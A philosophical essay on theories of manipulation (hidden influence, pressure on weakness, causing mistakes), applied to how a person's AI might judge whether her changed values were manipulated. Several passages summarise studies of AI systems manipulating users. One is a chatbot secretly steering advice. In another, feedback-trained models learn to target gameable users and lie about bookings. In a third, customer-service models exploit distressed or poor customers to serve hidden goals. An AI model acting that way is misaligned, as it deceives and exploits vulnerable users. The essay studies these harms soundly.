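In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic uses the question about willingness as a warning sign rather than a definition. It says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic does not conclude that an influence is acceptable whenever Claude would be comfortable disclosing it, and it separately tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses. That seems wise, since an influencer with no shame would always pass a test of willingness.

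Cohen raises two problems for the test. One is that someone may explain a tactic instead of using it. A mother who calmly says that she could make her daughter feel guilty, and leaves it there, has not made her feel guilty. If the daughter then does as she likes, this does not show that guilt trips depend on secrecy. A fair test has to use the same tactic and add the explanation.

The other problem Cohen raises is that some influences still work after they are fully explained. In an "open-label" placebo treatment, doctors tell patients that their pills are placebos, and there is growing evidence that the pills help anyway. Cohen regards this as open manipulation, which is debatable because the patients agree to take the pills knowing what they are. But the example does show that an influence can pass the disclosure test without working through reasons.

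### What happens when people are told

Whether an influence survives disclosure is partly an empirical question. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 people in the United States who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful. For example, it might push a person who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

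All participants talked to the same chatbot and sent it between seven and ten messages. After the third reply, about half saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic. These participants could open a reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. Everyone rated how true they thought a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation.

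Without the disclosures, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief that the chatbot was promoting. People given the disclosures moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also thought the advice was more biased and trusted the chatbot's intentions less, but their confidence in their final answers rose by about as much as the other group's.

So most of this chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing what it was doing, as we would expect from Strudler's definition. However, every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the same labels would also have weakened the effect of honest advice. If so, the fact that an influence fades after disclosure would not be a reliable sign of manipulation. The experiment also measured beliefs immediately after a short conversation, whereas Mara's values changed over weeks or months.

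Disclosure weakens other influences much less. It made no difference in the food-placement study that Douglas cites, and Smith and colleagues point to earlier research in which it backfired, for instance by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. This may be because people can discount a bad argument, once they know about it, more easily than they can discount a feeling or a habit. If so, the disclosure test will be least reliable for the slow, emotional influences that are most likely to change what someone values.

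### Which of Mara's influences were hidden

Mara's friend passes this test easily, because the friend would gladly have told Mara the purpose of the conversation, and Mara would still have had the arguments to think about.

The campaigner's case depends on what Mara knew. If she knew she was talking to a campaigner, she could have guessed that the facts were one-sided and looked up the rest, so the influence was not covert in Susser and colleagues' sense. If the campaigner posed as a neutral adviser, the intention was hidden and Bělohrad could call it manipulation. Ware's definition is stricter. Ware gives withholding information as an example of structuring someone's alternatives, so the definition would cover even a known campaigner if Mara did not realise how much the omissions were affecting her. It is reasonable to let this difficult case depend on what Mara knew, because a campaigner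 whom everyone recognises seems less objectionable than one in disguise.

The chatbot that exploited Mara's grief probably counts as a hidden influence, as it should. To recognize the influence, she would have had to notice that the chatbot brought up forests on the days when she missed her father most, and grieving people don't usually track this. But suppose the chatbot had told her, truthfully, that it mentioned forests on those days because she was more receptive then. She might have been too attached to it to care. The influence would then count as open, although it would be just as exploitative.

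The hidden-influence account clearly fails in the case of the relatives. They hid neither their tactics nor their aim, so every version of the account implies that they did not manipulate Mara, unless the moment when she came to agree with them counts as hidden. Philosophers who think of manipulation as a kind of pressure start from cases like this.

Mara may be equally unaware of how the video feed and the month in the forest changed her. Susser and colleagues would say that the forest did not manipulate her because nobody intended the influence, but nobody intended the feed to make her care about forests either. The company did intend to keep her watching, and if it hid how it was doing that, one could say that it manipulated her into watching and changed her values by accident. This distinguishes the two cases, but it does not settle whether a value that arises as a side effect of manipulation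 deserves less respect than one that arises from a month in the forest.

The hidden-influence account is more neutral than the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, because whether an influence was hidden does not depend on whether forests matter more than disaster relief.

The evidence is harder to get. Mara can tell the AI more about what she knew at the time than about what moved her, but somebody also has to know what the influencer was doing, and her AI would have at most the text of the exchange. Smith and colleagues could label the tactics reliably only because they made the chatbot plan each reply in advance and took the labels from its plan. When two of them labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier scored at most 0.11 against their labels.

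An influencer who knew about the criterion could evade it by being open. But if Smith and colleagues' result generalizes, giving a full explanation at the right moment would remove most of the benefit of some tactics, so the criterion would offer some protection even against a clever influencer. The influencer could keep more of the benefit by disclosing things where nobody looks, such as in the terms of service, or by giving a true explanation that leaves out the important part. The influencer could also switch to nagging.

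### Telling Mara afterwards

The disclosure test suits an AI that is deciding what to say next, because the AI can consider whether it would be willing to explain its approach and choose another if not. For a change that has already happened, applying the test means asking what Mara would have come to value if someone had told her about the influence at the time.

The AI might try to answer this by showing her now that the chatbot's messages clustered around the anniversary of her father's death, and asking whether she still wants to put forests first. If she were horrified, that would be important evidence, but if she shrugged, or was even grateful to the chatbot, it would mean much less, because she would be judging the explanation with the values the chatbot gave her.

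There is some evidence that late disclosure has less effect than early disclosure. Smith and colleagues told everyone about the chatbot's hidden aim at the end of their experiment. People who had received no warnings then thought less of its advice, but still rated the advice more favourably than did people who had seen the labels during the conversation.

Explaining how someone came to hold a value can also unsettle a value worth keeping. The AI could truthfully tell Mara that she took her friend's arguments seriously partly because she liked her friend, or that a month of good sleep and fresh air would make most people fond of wherever they had spent it. Either remark might weaken her commitment without giving her a reason to abandon it. The AI would also have chosen which of her values to explain this way, so it would need to tell her why it chose that one.

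## Manipulation as pressure and the exploitation of weakness

Mara's relatives told her what they wanted and what would happen if she refused. They made it painful for her to disagree, but they didn't trick her or stop her from thinking. Some philosophers start from cases like this and describe manipulation as a kind of pressure, stronger than rational persuasion but weaker than coercion.

### The scale from persuasion to coercion

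One of the earliest accounts of this kind comes from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a physician wants a patient to take a drug and makes it clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the physician. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation because it lies between persuading the patient and forcing them.

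The philosopher Joel Feinberg similarly places ways of getting people to act on a "spectrum of force", which runs from compulsion through coercion and manipulation to simple requests. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver add that manipulators stop trying to convince the other person in good faith and instead put calculated pressure on whatever they think will move that person. Coercion begins when the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist.

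Most of these philosophers claim only that some manipulation is pressure, so they can accept that a campaigner can mislead Mara without pressing her. Cohen's more serious objection is that even where pressure is involved, the amount of it doesn't match our judgements. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. On another day, a rich man who likes to toy with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the offer much harder to resist, yet only the threat is coercive. A teenager may likewise feel more pressure from the approval of someone he has a crush on than from the risk of arrest.

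Cohen also points out that the sentence "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" can be a fair warning, manipulative pressure or intimidation. Which it is depends on how the two people understand each other, and an AI reading the sentence in a message might not be able to tell.

### Rudinow's two definitions

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed a definition that depends less on the amount of pressure. In one of his examples, which Noggle quotes, a man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him after a fight with his wife. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later, the police bring him back and suggest that he stay overnight, and the clinic admits him.

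Smith seems to have manipulated both the police and the officer. He deceived the police about the danger he was in, but he told the officer exactly what he was going to do. A definition that mentioned only deception would therefore not cover what he did to the officer.

Rudinow first defined manipulating someone as trying to influence their behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only if the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. This made the separate mention of pressure unnecessary, so his final definition includes only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

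The change is an improvement. A landlord who raises the rent puts pressure on all his tenants, but this alone doesn't manipulate them. If he knows that one tenant is terrified of arguments, and starts an argument whenever she asks for repairs, he is exploiting her fear. Rudinow included the word "supposed" because he was defining attempts to manipulate, and an influencer can be wrong about someone's weaknesses. Mara's AI has to judge a change that has already happened, so it would need to know whether the weakness was real and whether it made a difference.

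The definition leaves open what deception and exploiting a weakness have in common. Noggle has since tried to unite them, arguing that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own judgement.

### What counts as a weakness

Defining a weakness as a departure from ideal rationality, such as a compulsion or a tendency to panic, doesn't fit Smith's case very well, because there is nothing irrational about admitting a man whom the police have just talked down from a water tower. Cohen's example of a shrewd beggar raises the same problem. The beggar follows a family into an expensive chocolate shop and then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity, but he would not have stopped in the street a minute earlier. Now his hand is in his pocket, his children are watching, and the chocolates make the beggar's need look more urgent. Cohen argues that the beggar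 manipulates the father, although the father acts on his own values and makes no mistake. Cohen also thinks some readiness to give way to others is healthy, since they often see things we have missed.

A weakness could instead be a trait the person would rather not have. This definition lets people decide for themselves what counts as a weakness, and it works well for someone who hates being so easy to flatter. However, the father in the chocolate shop is probably glad to be compassionate. People can also want to be rid of traits they would be worse without. A man who has cheated his friend might wish he had no conscience, but that wouldn't make it manipulative for the friend to reproach him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulation at all, though Cohen adds that one can still "rub it in" manipulatively.

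If we define a weakness as a temporary condition, such as grief, loneliness or exhaustion, it is easier to recognise, because we can compare the person's reactions with their usual ones. But this definition leaves out lasting traits, such as a lifelong fear of rejection. Temporary conditions can also help people see what matters. Someone who falls seriously ill may realise that they care more about their children than their career, and still think so after they recover.

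The same feeling can therefore be a weakness in one case and a source of moral insight in another. Love for a sick child may teach a parent to care about everyone with the same illness, but someone can also exploit their partner's love by threatening to leave in order to win an unrelated argument. Shame can make people realise that they have been cruel, but an advertiser can also make them ashamed of their skin to sell them a cream. Compassion may be what first led Mara to care about disaster relief.

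These examples suggest that people exploit a feeling when they use it to settle a question on which it has no bearing. A child's suffering is a reason to care about the illness that causes it, but a partner's threat to leave is no reason to think that the partner is right. This account seems better than any of the three definitions of weakness, but it has two problems. It implies that the beggar doesn't exploit anyone's feelings, because his need does bear on whether to give him money. It also requires a view about which feelings bear on which questions, and the idea that manipulation bypasses reason had much the same problem with emotions that fit the situation.

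### The European Union's prohibitions

European Union law also restricts the exploitation of weakness. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation, according to a summary by EPR, a European network of disability services. Both bans apply only if the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

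A list like this avoids defining weakness in general, but it leaves some weaknesses out. An earlier draft, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, also mentioned "known or predicted personality traits". Grief alone is not on the final list, so a chatbot that exploited it would more likely fall under the ban on manipulative techniques. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) were meant to make the bans easier to apply, but the law firm Freshfields notes that they are not binding, that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, and that each case needs its own assessment.

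Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, objected that the Parliament's draft dealt only with distorted behaviour. They proposed banning the distortion of preferences as well, because a system could change people's preferences now and affect their behaviour much later. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, raises a related problem with chatbots that people talk to for months or years. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook thinks it is unlikely to prevent harm from many conversations that each seem insignificant.

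The condition of significant harm can't determine whether Mara's AI should respect her new values, though it makes sense for a regulator, who has to decide which products to ban. If she moves a million dollars from relief to forests, some victims of disasters will be worse off, and one could call that significant harm. But they will be just as badly off if it was her friend's argument that persuaded her. Deciding whether the change was harmful on balance would mean weighing the forests against the victims, which a process criterion is meant to avoid.

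Looking only at harm to Mara doesn't help either. She may be happier since she began to care about forests, and manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits its target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms the target.

### Do AI systems target vulnerable people?

An AI product can learn to exploit people's weaknesses even if the company that makes it doesn't know what they are. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small, safety-trained language model, had it talk to the simulated users, and repeatedly retrained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Most users rewarded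 sound advice, but a few "gameable" ones rewarded encouragement to give in.

In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users, even when they made up only 2% of all users, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the gameable users from clues in their background, even when those clues did not describe them as gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In another setting, the model learned to lie to users about having booked their tickets. When the researchers used a second model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the model began talking users out of booking instead.

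This experiment shows what training on approval can produce if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many real people do. Evidence from real users is less direct. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of the Claude conversations they analysed. The potential for distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions was more common in conversations with more vulnerable users. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with this potential received more approval than average, so training on such ratings could encourage distortion. But the data are observational, and vulnerable people may talk more about relationships and health, where the potential for distortion was higher.

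Companies train chatbots to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a model used by millions of people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, whose developers increased engagement over 15 versions. With one version, engagement fell even though a program that predicted users' preferences favoured its answers 70.7% of the time. The developers then aimed to keep this figure below 65%. That is a sensible precaution against exploiting the predictor's errors, but a chatbot could also raise actual engagement by making lonely people dependent on it.

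The most detailed recent evidence concerns models that follow a hidden instruction, not models that learned to exploit people through training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday situations. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other. For example, one model always advised an airline customer to take a $420 refund over a $150 voucher. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

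To test whether models were targeting weakness, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who said money was extremely tight with otherwise identical customers who said it was not an issue, and did the same for anxious and calm customers. They measured how much more often a model used the customer's disclosure as a reason or as pressure once it had the hidden goal. Among the nine open-source models, this increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those who weren't, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. In the newest Gemini model, the differences were 21.6 and 19.4 points.

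Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or money worries in this way. But having nobody to talk to made no difference, and the open-source models exploited people who lacked knowledge slightly less than people who had it. One of OpenAI's models, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never promoted the hidden goal, so developers can prevent this behaviour. The study shows that many current models will use a weakness against someone without being told to look for one, though it measured only what the models wrote, not whether real customers gave in.

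### The relatives' threats

The pressure account fits the case of Mara's relatives better than the accounts based on bypassing or hiding. Like the physician, the relatives penalized disagreement without going as far as coercion.

Rudinow's definition also requires a weakness, and it is less clear that Mara has one. Her need for affection is not irrational or temporary, and she may be glad that she loves her family. The relatives exploited that need only in the sense that they used it to settle a question to which it was irrelevant.

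This explains why she gave in, but not why she came to agree. The physician's patient takes the drug without believing it is the best course. If Mara had stopped at that point, she would have funded forests while privately preferring relief. Something else must have completed the change in her values, such as habit or a wish to feel consistent. Perhaps she read about forests to please her relatives and found the books convincing. In that case, the pressure led her to good reasons she might otherwise have missed. Many people love music because their parents made them practise the piano, and we don't usually think they should distrust that love.

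The AI might therefore try to find out whether Mara's new value still depends on the pressure. If her relatives assured her that they would love her whatever she did with the money, and her interest in forests then faded, that would be strong evidence that the value was never fully hers. If her interest survived, the AI would learn less, because a value can outlast the pressure that produced it.

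### The chatbot and Mara's grief

The chatbot fits Rudinow's definition more easily. Mara's grief was a temporary condition that made her easier to influence, and by the end it was also a source of pressure.

But grief need not be a weakness. Suppose she had come to care about forests because an old colleague of her father's wrote to her after the funeral about the wood where he used to walk on Sundays. She would have been equally vulnerable and moved by the same grief, yet hardly anyone would object. The colleague would have told her something about her father and left her to decide what to make of it. The chatbot kept returning to the subject when she was least able to resist, whether or not it had anything to tell her.

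Mara's AI could check the timing if she shared the log. It could compare the days when she was grieving most with ordinary days, much as Jiang and colleagues compared anxious customers with calm ones. If the chatbot mentioned forests on most of the bad days and hardly ever on the others, that would be good evidence of targeting, but it would not prove that the targeting changed her values.

The AI could also ask her again in a few months. If she had lost interest in forests by the time she could talk calmly about her father, her grief had probably caused the interest. If she still cared about them, the AI couldn't conclude that the chatbot had done nothing wrong, because the chatbot may have tied the forests to her father so firmly that the link outlasted her grief. But people also keep perfectly good commitments that they made in mourning.

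Rudinow's definition is also hard to apply to chatbots, because it requires someone to suppose that the target has a weakness. If the chatbot learned its timing from users' approval, as the model did in Williams and colleagues' experiment, perhaps nobody ever supposed anything about Mara.

### The other histories and the requirements

Mara's friend put no pressure on her and gave her weeks to think. The campaigner didn't pressure her either, and exploited a weakness only if not knowing the other side of the argument counts as one. By that standard, almost everyone who recommends something exploits a weakness. The video feed may have exploited a habit that Mara would rather not have, but the habit better explains why she kept watching than why she came to love what she saw. She may have been exhausted and lonely when she went to the forest, and so as easy to influence as when she encountered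 the chatbot. But nobody took advantage of this, so the account correctly treats the month in the forest as legitimate.

So an account based on pressure and weakness can sort all four clear cases correctly, as long as it doesn't count every strong feeling as a weakness. The AI can also get some of the evidence it needs, since threats and appeals to distress often leave traces in messages, though a threat spoken over dinner leaves no text to check. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to tell replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. The best program was right 83% of the time when it could read both the customer's message and the reply, compared with 50% for guessing. It was worse at spotting exploitation of vulnerable customers than of the others, possibly because comforting people and exploiting them involve many of the same words. Programs trained on three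 kinds of disclosure were also noticeably worse at recognising exploitation of a fourth, and none of the four was grief.

Whether the account is neutral about values depends on what counts as a weakness. When we decide which feelings are irrational, or what they are relevant to, we can easily assume a view about whether forests matter. We could avoid this by asking Mara which of her traits she would rather not have, but her answer may have changed along with her values. She might once have been embarrassed by how easily grief moved her, and now be thankful for it.

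An influencer who knew the criterion would avoid open threats and obvious references to distress. The exploitation might still be detected, because Jiang and colleagues' programs recognised it even when the models were instructed to hide their goal and sound balanced. The influencer would be safer replacing threats with rewards. Mara's relatives could stop threatening to withdraw their affection and instead be a little warmer whenever she talked about forests.

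## Manipulation as causing a mistake

If Mara's relatives stopped threatening her and rewarded her with warmth instead, it would be harder to say that they were pressuring her or exploiting a weakness. But they could still lead her to mistake their affection for a sign that forests matter. Perhaps all manipulators cause mistakes of some kind, whether they lie, nag or play on people's feelings. An account like this would suit Mara's AI, which can often check whether she has made a mistake without knowing who caused it or why.

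### Leading people astray

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* compares a manipulator to someone who operates a machine by its levers. The levers are a person's beliefs, desires and emotions, and each has norms that people generally try to meet. To act manipulatively is to try to move someone further from meeting those norms.

Beliefs should be true, and people making a decision should attend to all the relevant true beliefs and no others. Lying therefore counts as manipulation, and so does distracting someone with irrelevant truths or leaving out a relevant one. In one of Noggle's examples, a charity collects money for a good cause without mentioning that a very high share of it goes on overheads, including large salaries.

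A person's desires should match their own view of what they have most reason to do. Satan tells the truth when he reminds the fasting Christ that he is hungry and could turn stones into bread. But he is trying to make Christ want the bread more than the fast, even though Christ believes he has more reason to keep fasting.

Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it. Noggle imagines that Jill is anxious about losing her job while she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. If Jack brings up her job so that she will be too anxious to argue, he is manipulating her. Her anxiety may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays.

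Iago's treatment of Othello is a particularly clear case because it violates several of these norms at once. Iago wants Othello to believe that his wife, Desdemona, is having an affair with Cassio, but much of the time he only hints at it. When Desdemona's handkerchief turns up in Cassio's possession, Othello takes it as evidence, though he would normally have thought nothing of it. Iago also inflames Othello's jealousy, until Othello kills Desdemona. We can identify Othello's mistake without a theory of value, because Desdemona is faithful and he has no grounds for jealousy. Othello himself is horrified when he learns the truth.

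The account also explains why some non-rational influences seem harmless. Someone might describe starving children in vivid detail so that a listener feels as much concern as the children's suffering deserves. Noggle doesn't count this as manipulation, because the speaker is trying to bring the listener's feelings closer to what is appropriate. A therapist may likewise use conditioning to help patients want what they already think they have reason to want. The same techniques would be manipulative if someone used them to move people in the other direction.

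Cohen considers this perhaps the most compelling view of manipulation in the literature, but objects that manipulation can also have good results. In Freud's account of psychoanalysis, a therapist gets a patient to transfer to him the love she once felt for a parent, to help uncover secrets she is hiding. Cohen thinks this is clearly manipulation, even if it leaves the patient better able to act on her own judgement.

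Cohen's objection raises the question of whether Mara's AI should look for mistakes in the value she ended up with or in the steps that led her to it. Only a test of the steps would be a process criterion.

In Claudia Mills's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons "disguised as good". That fits Iago's hints, but Noggle replies that some manipulators don't offer reasons at all. A man who sulks until his friend gives in, for example, is not presenting his bad mood as an argument.

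Anne Barnhill keeps Noggle's norms but adds that the target must fall short of them in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or probably not in this case. This condition could excuse someone who exaggerates the dangers of smoking to get a friend to quit. It is less helpful for changes of value, because what is good for Mara depends partly on what she cares about. Now that she loves forests, protecting them may make her life better, which would count in the chatbot's favour.

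### Giving in as a mistake

It is less obvious that people make a mistake when they give in to pressure. A parent who buys a phone for a nagging teenager may have no false beliefs and no inappropriate emotions. Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, meaning against their own judgement of what is best. Akrasia is a mistake too, so pressure and trickery both involve mistakes. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, calls the resulting theory the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes.

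As Cohen reconstructs the argument, an influencer can make refusing so unpleasant, or agreeing so rewarding, that giving in really is the target's best option. A target who then gives in is acting sensibly. Manipulative pressure, by contrast, is too weak to make giving in the best option, but the target gives in anyway. On this view, nagging is a kind of temptation in which the target wants peace and quiet more than they think it is worth.

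Cohen doubts this. In Barnhill's case of the family camping trip, the parent who loses the argument may correctly judge that going is now better than disappointing the children. The parent was not coerced or irrational, but this still looks like manipulation. Cohen also imagines a woman who can't make up her mind, although one option is plainly best by her own standards. Her friend worries that she will miss her chance and pesters her until she shouts that she'll take that option. Cohen says that the friend has manipulated her by pressure, but that she has made the right choice and has not acted against her own judgement.

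One could reply that the parent changed the situation, not the other parent's mind. *Manipulative Actions* sets such cases aside, comparing them to herding cattle rather than riding a horse. But Cohen points out that Noggle has since counted some nudges as manipulative, and a nudge may also change only the situation. The reply also doesn't help with the friend who pesters. In *Manipulation: A Debate*, De Marco and Davies introduce an exchange, scheduled for September 2026, in which Noggle and Cohen respond to each other's theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it an open question whether the claim about akrasia will prove convincing.

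Even if Noggle is right, akrasia, like pressure, may explain why Mara gave in to her relatives but not why she came to agree with them. Once she shared their view, she judged that funding forests was best, so she was no longer acting akratically by funding them.

The AI would therefore have to find a different mistake in how her values changed, such as wishful thinking, and her relatives' messages wouldn't show whether she had made one.

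### Responding badly to reasons

Some philosophers describe the damage as a failure to respond properly to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jason Hanna's suggestion that at least some manipulators intentionally use non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to act on reasons in order to undermine their efforts to respond to reasons. The targets may fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason, so Renzo's account covers tricking someone into doing the right thing.

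Gorin, who had argued that manipulators needn't bypass reason, later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. As Cohen quotes the definition, deliberate, non-coercive influence is manipulative if the influencer (1) thinks the target lacks sufficient reason to do what the influencer wants, (2) thinks the target has sufficient reason but isn't motivated by that reason, (3) is motivated by that reason but leads the target to act for a different one, or (4) uses a method that doesn't reliably track reasons, such as background music.

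Cohen tests Gorin's definition with a story about Dina, who is wondering whether to go to a party. David tells her, truthfully, that she would meet people there who could help her career, but he is really hoping she will bring a friend he wants to go out with. Cohen thinks David is not manipulating Dina if she asked for his advice, but is manipulating her if he approached her, knowing that she is attracted to him. Gorin's definition doesn't explain why it should matter who started the conversation.

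A more serious problem for Mara's AI is that David's motives don't affect how good Dina's reason is. Suppose the friend who argued with Mara secretly worked for a forest charity and cared only about getting a bonus. By Gorin's definition, the friend would be a manipulator, but the arguments would be just as sound and the evidence just as balanced. The friend's motives are a poor guide to whether Mara has been misled, though they may matter when we judge the friend, as they do for Michael Klenk, who defines manipulation as a kind of carelessness about reasons.

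The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general difficulty. Philosophers distinguish many kinds of reasons, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential ones. Mara's relatives gave her a prudential reason to fund forests but not a moral one. Whether she had an objective reason depends on what forests are worth, and whether she had a subjective one depends on what she already believed and cared about. The AI could conclude that she responded well or badly to her reasons, depending on which kind it considered. The same difficulty affects the Mistake Account if we can restate that account in terms of tracking reasons, as Noggle suggests.

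### Whose standard makes a value mistaken?

A belief is mistaken if it is false, but it is much less clear what would make a value mistaken. *Manipulative Actions* discusses a similar problem about emotions and relevance. Reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, and nobody has a procedure for determining which facts are relevant to a decision. Noggle considers an objective standard, the target's standard and the influencer's, and chooses the influencer's. On this view, people act manipulatively when they try to move someone away from what they themselves think is ideal for that person.

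One of Noggle's reasons is that lying works the same way. People lie when they assert what they believe to be false, even if it turns out to be true. The other is that prohibiting manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell when they are doing it, and they can usually tell what they think is ideal. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* adds that this approach avoids difficult debates about autonomy and practical rationality. Hanna, however, prefers an objective standard, and Barnhill thinks our ordinary use of the word "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point.

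The same options are available for values, but they all cause trouble for Mara's AI:

1. To conclude that someone led Mara into a mistaken value, the AI needs a standard by which it is a mistake to value forests above disaster relief.
2. The standard could be objective, or it could be the influencer's or Mara's own.
3. If it is objective, the AI has to know whether forests really matter more than relief, which a usable criterion must not presuppose.
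4. If it is the influencer's, nobody who sincerely puts forests first can lead Mara astray by getting her to do the same, however fanatical they are.
5. If it is Mara's own, it must come either from the values she had before the change or from the values she has now.
6. By her old values, putting forests first is a mistake however she came to do it, so even the friend with good arguments led her astray.
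7. By her new values, putting forests first is correct, so even the chatbot improved her.
8. So none of these standards lets the AI sort the clear cases correctly without first deciding which values are right.

An objective standard might still help in extreme cases. If someone had taught Mara to enjoy cruelty, few people would object if the AI called that a mistake. But forests and disaster relief are both respectable causes, and most disputes about a principal's values will probably be more like this one.

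Noggle accepts the fourth step's implication that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not acting manipulatively, since the racist thinks the fear is appropriate. We can condemn him for his racism instead, and he may be worse than a manipulator who only pretends to share it. A fanatic who lied to Mara about forests would still be manipulating her, because he would be giving her beliefs he thought were false. If he believed his own exaggerations, he would not be manipulating her. That may be a fair verdict on the fanatic, but Mara would be just as misinformed. The standard also can't apply to the video feed's recommendation system unless the system has some view of what is ideal for her.

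The sixth step is the easiest to challenge. Before she changed, Mara valued disaster relief, but she may also have wanted to keep learning what matters and to change her mind if somebody gave her a good reason. By that standard, her friend didn't lead her into a mistake.

Economists face a similar problem when they want to help people choose better. *Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges* asks how economists can call a choice mistaken without imposing their own values. One answer, which the essay criticises, is to judge people's choices by their own "true" preferences.

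*When Choices Are Mistakes* describes an experiment that shows how one might use a person's own standard to identify mistakes. Participants said which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, and then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers let them reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that people would not maintain once they fully understood it.

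Rules of consistency can't settle Mara's case, because she could consistently put either relief or forests first. But the method suggests that the AI should look for standards she accepted before the change and still accepts. The best candidate is accuracy, because she presumably didn't want to be wrong about the facts when she cared most about relief, and still doesn't.

### Looking for mistakes behind the value

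The AI could therefore leave the value alone and look for mistakes in the beliefs, attention and emotions that led Mara to it. This would work well for Othello. His wish to kill Desdemona depended on a false belief about her, and finding out how Cassio got the handkerchief would be enough to correct it.

The campaigner told Mara nothing false but left out what the same money does after an earthquake. By Noggle's norm for attention, this omission could mislead her much as a lie would. The AI can call the omitted facts relevant without taking sides, because Mara would have called them relevant when she put relief first, and she probably still would. She may also believe, falsely, that the campaigner covered the main facts on both sides. If so, the AI can show her what was missing.

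It is harder to say how much attention each fact deserves. The extinction of a beetle and the collapse of a school both bear on her decision, but how she should divide her attention between them depends on how much beetles and schoolchildren matter. The AI can point out that she heard nothing about earthquakes, but it can't design a perfectly balanced briefing without making some value judgement. In this case, the method detects a gross omission but not a subtle difference in emphasis.

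A value can outlast a mistake, just as it can outlast pressure. A man might start learning Welsh because he wrongly believes that his grandfather spoke it, and love the language by the time he discovers the truth. If Mara hears about the earthquakes and goes back to relief, the omission had probably kept her attached to forests. If she still prefers forests, the omission may have changed her mind at the time, but her preference no longer depends on it.

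The chatbot that exploited Mara's grief may not have told her anything false either, and grieving for a father is not inappropriate. But it drew her attention to her grief while she was forming a view about forests, much as Jack drew Jill's attention to her job. It also led her to feel that turning away from forests would be like losing him again. That feeling misrepresents her situation, because her father is dead whatever she funds, and she can remember him without buying trees. The AI can tell her this without having an opinion about forests.

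So far, this is the right result for the right reason. But suppose Mara answers that she knows she can't lose her father twice, and that looking after forests has become her way of being loyal to him. People disagree about how much, if anything, the living owe the dead. The AI would be taking a side in that disagreement if it insisted that her grief was irrelevant to how she spends the money.

In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry about it when only sadness or regret is appropriate. To agree that anger is inappropriate, we need to know why she cancelled, but we also need a view about what friends owe each other.

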